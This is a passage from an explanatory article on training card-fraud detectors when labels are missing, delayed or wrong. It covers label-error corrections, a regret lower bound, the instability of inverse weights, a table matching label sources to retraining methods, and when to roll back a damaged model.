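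The bank could instead treat silence as a "legitimate" label that is wrong for 70% of attacks. With b at 0.7 and a at 0, the adjustment for wrong labels divides the observed share of 0.15 by 0.3 and gives the correct 0.5. This is Elkan and Noto's formula with the group's own labeling rate, so the bank again has to get that rate from another source.

The method fits random audits much better because auditors record both verdicts and the bank knows each payment's chance of selection. It may also fit investigations if the bank records everything that influenced the choice of cases, but investigators sometimes act on hunches they don't record.

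Chen and colleagues offer an alternative to such hunches when a bank randomly assigns cases to reviewers who check different shares of them. Suppose one team checks 30% of its payments and finds fraud in 20% of all its payments, while another checks 10% and finds fraud in 8%. The first team checks 20 percentage points more and finds 12 points more fraud, so 60% of its extra checks find fraud. Under a strong condition on how the teams' choices relate to the hidden information, 60% is also the fraud rate of the whole group. If both teams start with the most suspicious payments, 60% is probably too high for the whole group.

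Without that condition, the method gives a range for the fraud rate. The first team has shown that at least 20% of the payments are fraudulent and at least 10% are genuine, so the fraud rate is between 20% and 90%. This range is very wide, but it is enough to flag the group if the threshold is 20%.

### A limit that no model can beat

A companion paper by Dhama (2026), in *The Fundamental Limits of Fraud Detection in Card Payment Networks*, gives a lower bound on the losses from missing and faulty labels. It concerns regret, which is the extra loss a learning system suffers compared with the best policy in a given set. For some sequence of payments, regret is at least

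C × √[ (K × T + D) × log N / ((1 − γ)(1 − δ)(1 − a − b)²) ]

The whole fraction is under the square root. In words:

- T is the number of payments, and K is the number of possible actions (approve, challenge or decline, so 3).
- D is the total delay of all the labels that eventually arrive.
- N measures how many policies the system has to choose between.
- γ is the share of labels that never arrive because nobody reports them.
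- δ is the share of payments that the bank declines.
- a and b are the label error rates from before, and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

Longer delays, more unreported cases, more declined payments and more label errors all raise the limit. These losses of information multiply together. If the share of labels that people report rises from 20% to 80%, the limit halves. If each error rate is 10%, the limit is 25% higher than with perfect labels.

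Dhama concludes that better reporting may be worth more than a better model. The theorem supports the value of better reporting more than it supports the comparison with a better model, because regret only compares a system with the best policy in its set. A better model may contain a better policy, and regret doesn't measure that gain. Dhama also notes that the bound doesn't show how close any real system is to the limit.

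The formula can't hold literally when almost no labels arrive, because it then grows without limit. Each payment can add at most 1 to regret, so regret can't exceed T. The bound is best used as a guide to what makes learning harder, and a bank can't use it to calculate its losses.

### When the chance of a label is close to zero

Inverse weights become very large when labels are rare. The table shows what happens when a bank that knows the exact chance of a label uses these weights to estimate the number of attacks in a group that contains 1,000 attacks.

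| Chance of a label | Weight | Labels expected | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 500 | 3% |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 100% |

In the last row, there is a 37% chance that no label arrives and the estimate is zero. Each label that arrives adds 1,000 attacks to the estimate. A small error in the assumed chance that an attack gets labeled also matters. If the true chance is 0.1% and the bank assumes 0.2%, the estimate will on average be half what it should be.

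Engineers can limit the weights, but this brings back some of the original error. For Dhama's small regional bank, raising the estimated reporting rate from 15% to 45% lowers the weight from 6.7 to 2.2. If the true rate is 15%, the 15 reports from every 100 frauds then count as 33 frauds instead of 100. *PUe* (2026) normalizes the weights, which controls their total, but one rare label can still count for far more than the others.

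If a group has no chance of being labeled, its weight would be 1/0, and there are no labels to weight. The records would look the same whether the group had no attacks or 10,000. This happens with made-up people who are still building up credit, and when a bank declines every payment to one type of shop and checks none of them. The prediction model will still produce a number for such payments, but it extrapolates from other payments, and no label can correct it. The bank has to give these cases a chance of being labeled, usually through an audit, before any of these formulas can help.

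### Which method fits which labels

| How the labels arrive | What to do when retraining | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators check flagged cases | Keep both verdicts, and don't assume that passed cases are similar | Attacks that the detector never flags |
| Victims report fraud | Wait for the reports, relabel, search for similar cases, and correct each group with its own labeling rate | Groups where hardly anyone reports |
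| Auditors check random cases | Weight each case by one divided by its chance of selection, possibly with Dhama's predictions | Very small groups, and attacks that fool auditors |
| Reviewers of different strictness get cases at random | Use Chen and colleagues' estimates or ranges | Cases that no reviewer would check |
| A label arrives months later for a whole account | Leave out recent payments by new accounts, and relabel the full history after a write-off | Criminals who haven't yet stopped paying |
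| Customers may file false disputes | Adjust for error rates measured by independent checks | Error rates that change as people learn the rules |
| The detector supplies its own labels, or nobody does | Leave the benign labels out and start an audit | Everything until the audit has results |

Most banks have several of these routes, which is a good reason to record the source of every label. Adding artificial frauds to the training data, as Paladini and colleagues did, can supplement any of these methods.

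### When to go back to an earlier version

If false labels have already made the detector worse, rolling back to an earlier version may be the quickest remedy. The bank should first compare both versions on recent attacks from a trusted set.

If the old version catches 70 of 100 recent attacks and the new one catches 55, the bank should roll back. If the old version catches only 45, thieves have probably changed their methods, and it is better to keep the new version while repairing the data. If each version catches many attacks that the other misses, the bank can run both and hold a payment when either flags it, but it would have to raise both thresholds to avoid extra false alarms.

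Engineers can use the label records to find when false labels first entered the training data, then go back to the last version of the detector from before that date. If the labels have been wrong from the start, no clean version exists, and the bank needs a new one trained on audited and corrected cases.

Rolling back the model leaves the false labels in the training data, so the next automatic retraining would bring the problem back. Engineers should pause retraining, correct or remove the false labels, and then train a new version from scratch. If they continue training the damaged version, it may keep some of what it learned from the false labels. Wolf and colleagues saw a similar effect in language models, which did better when each round restarted from the original version.

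This repair can take weeks because somebody has to check the suspect labels, but the bank shouldn't wait for it before deciding whether to roll back. If replayed attacks start getting through on the day of a release and the old version still stops them, the bank has enough evidence to switch back that day and look for the cause afterwards.
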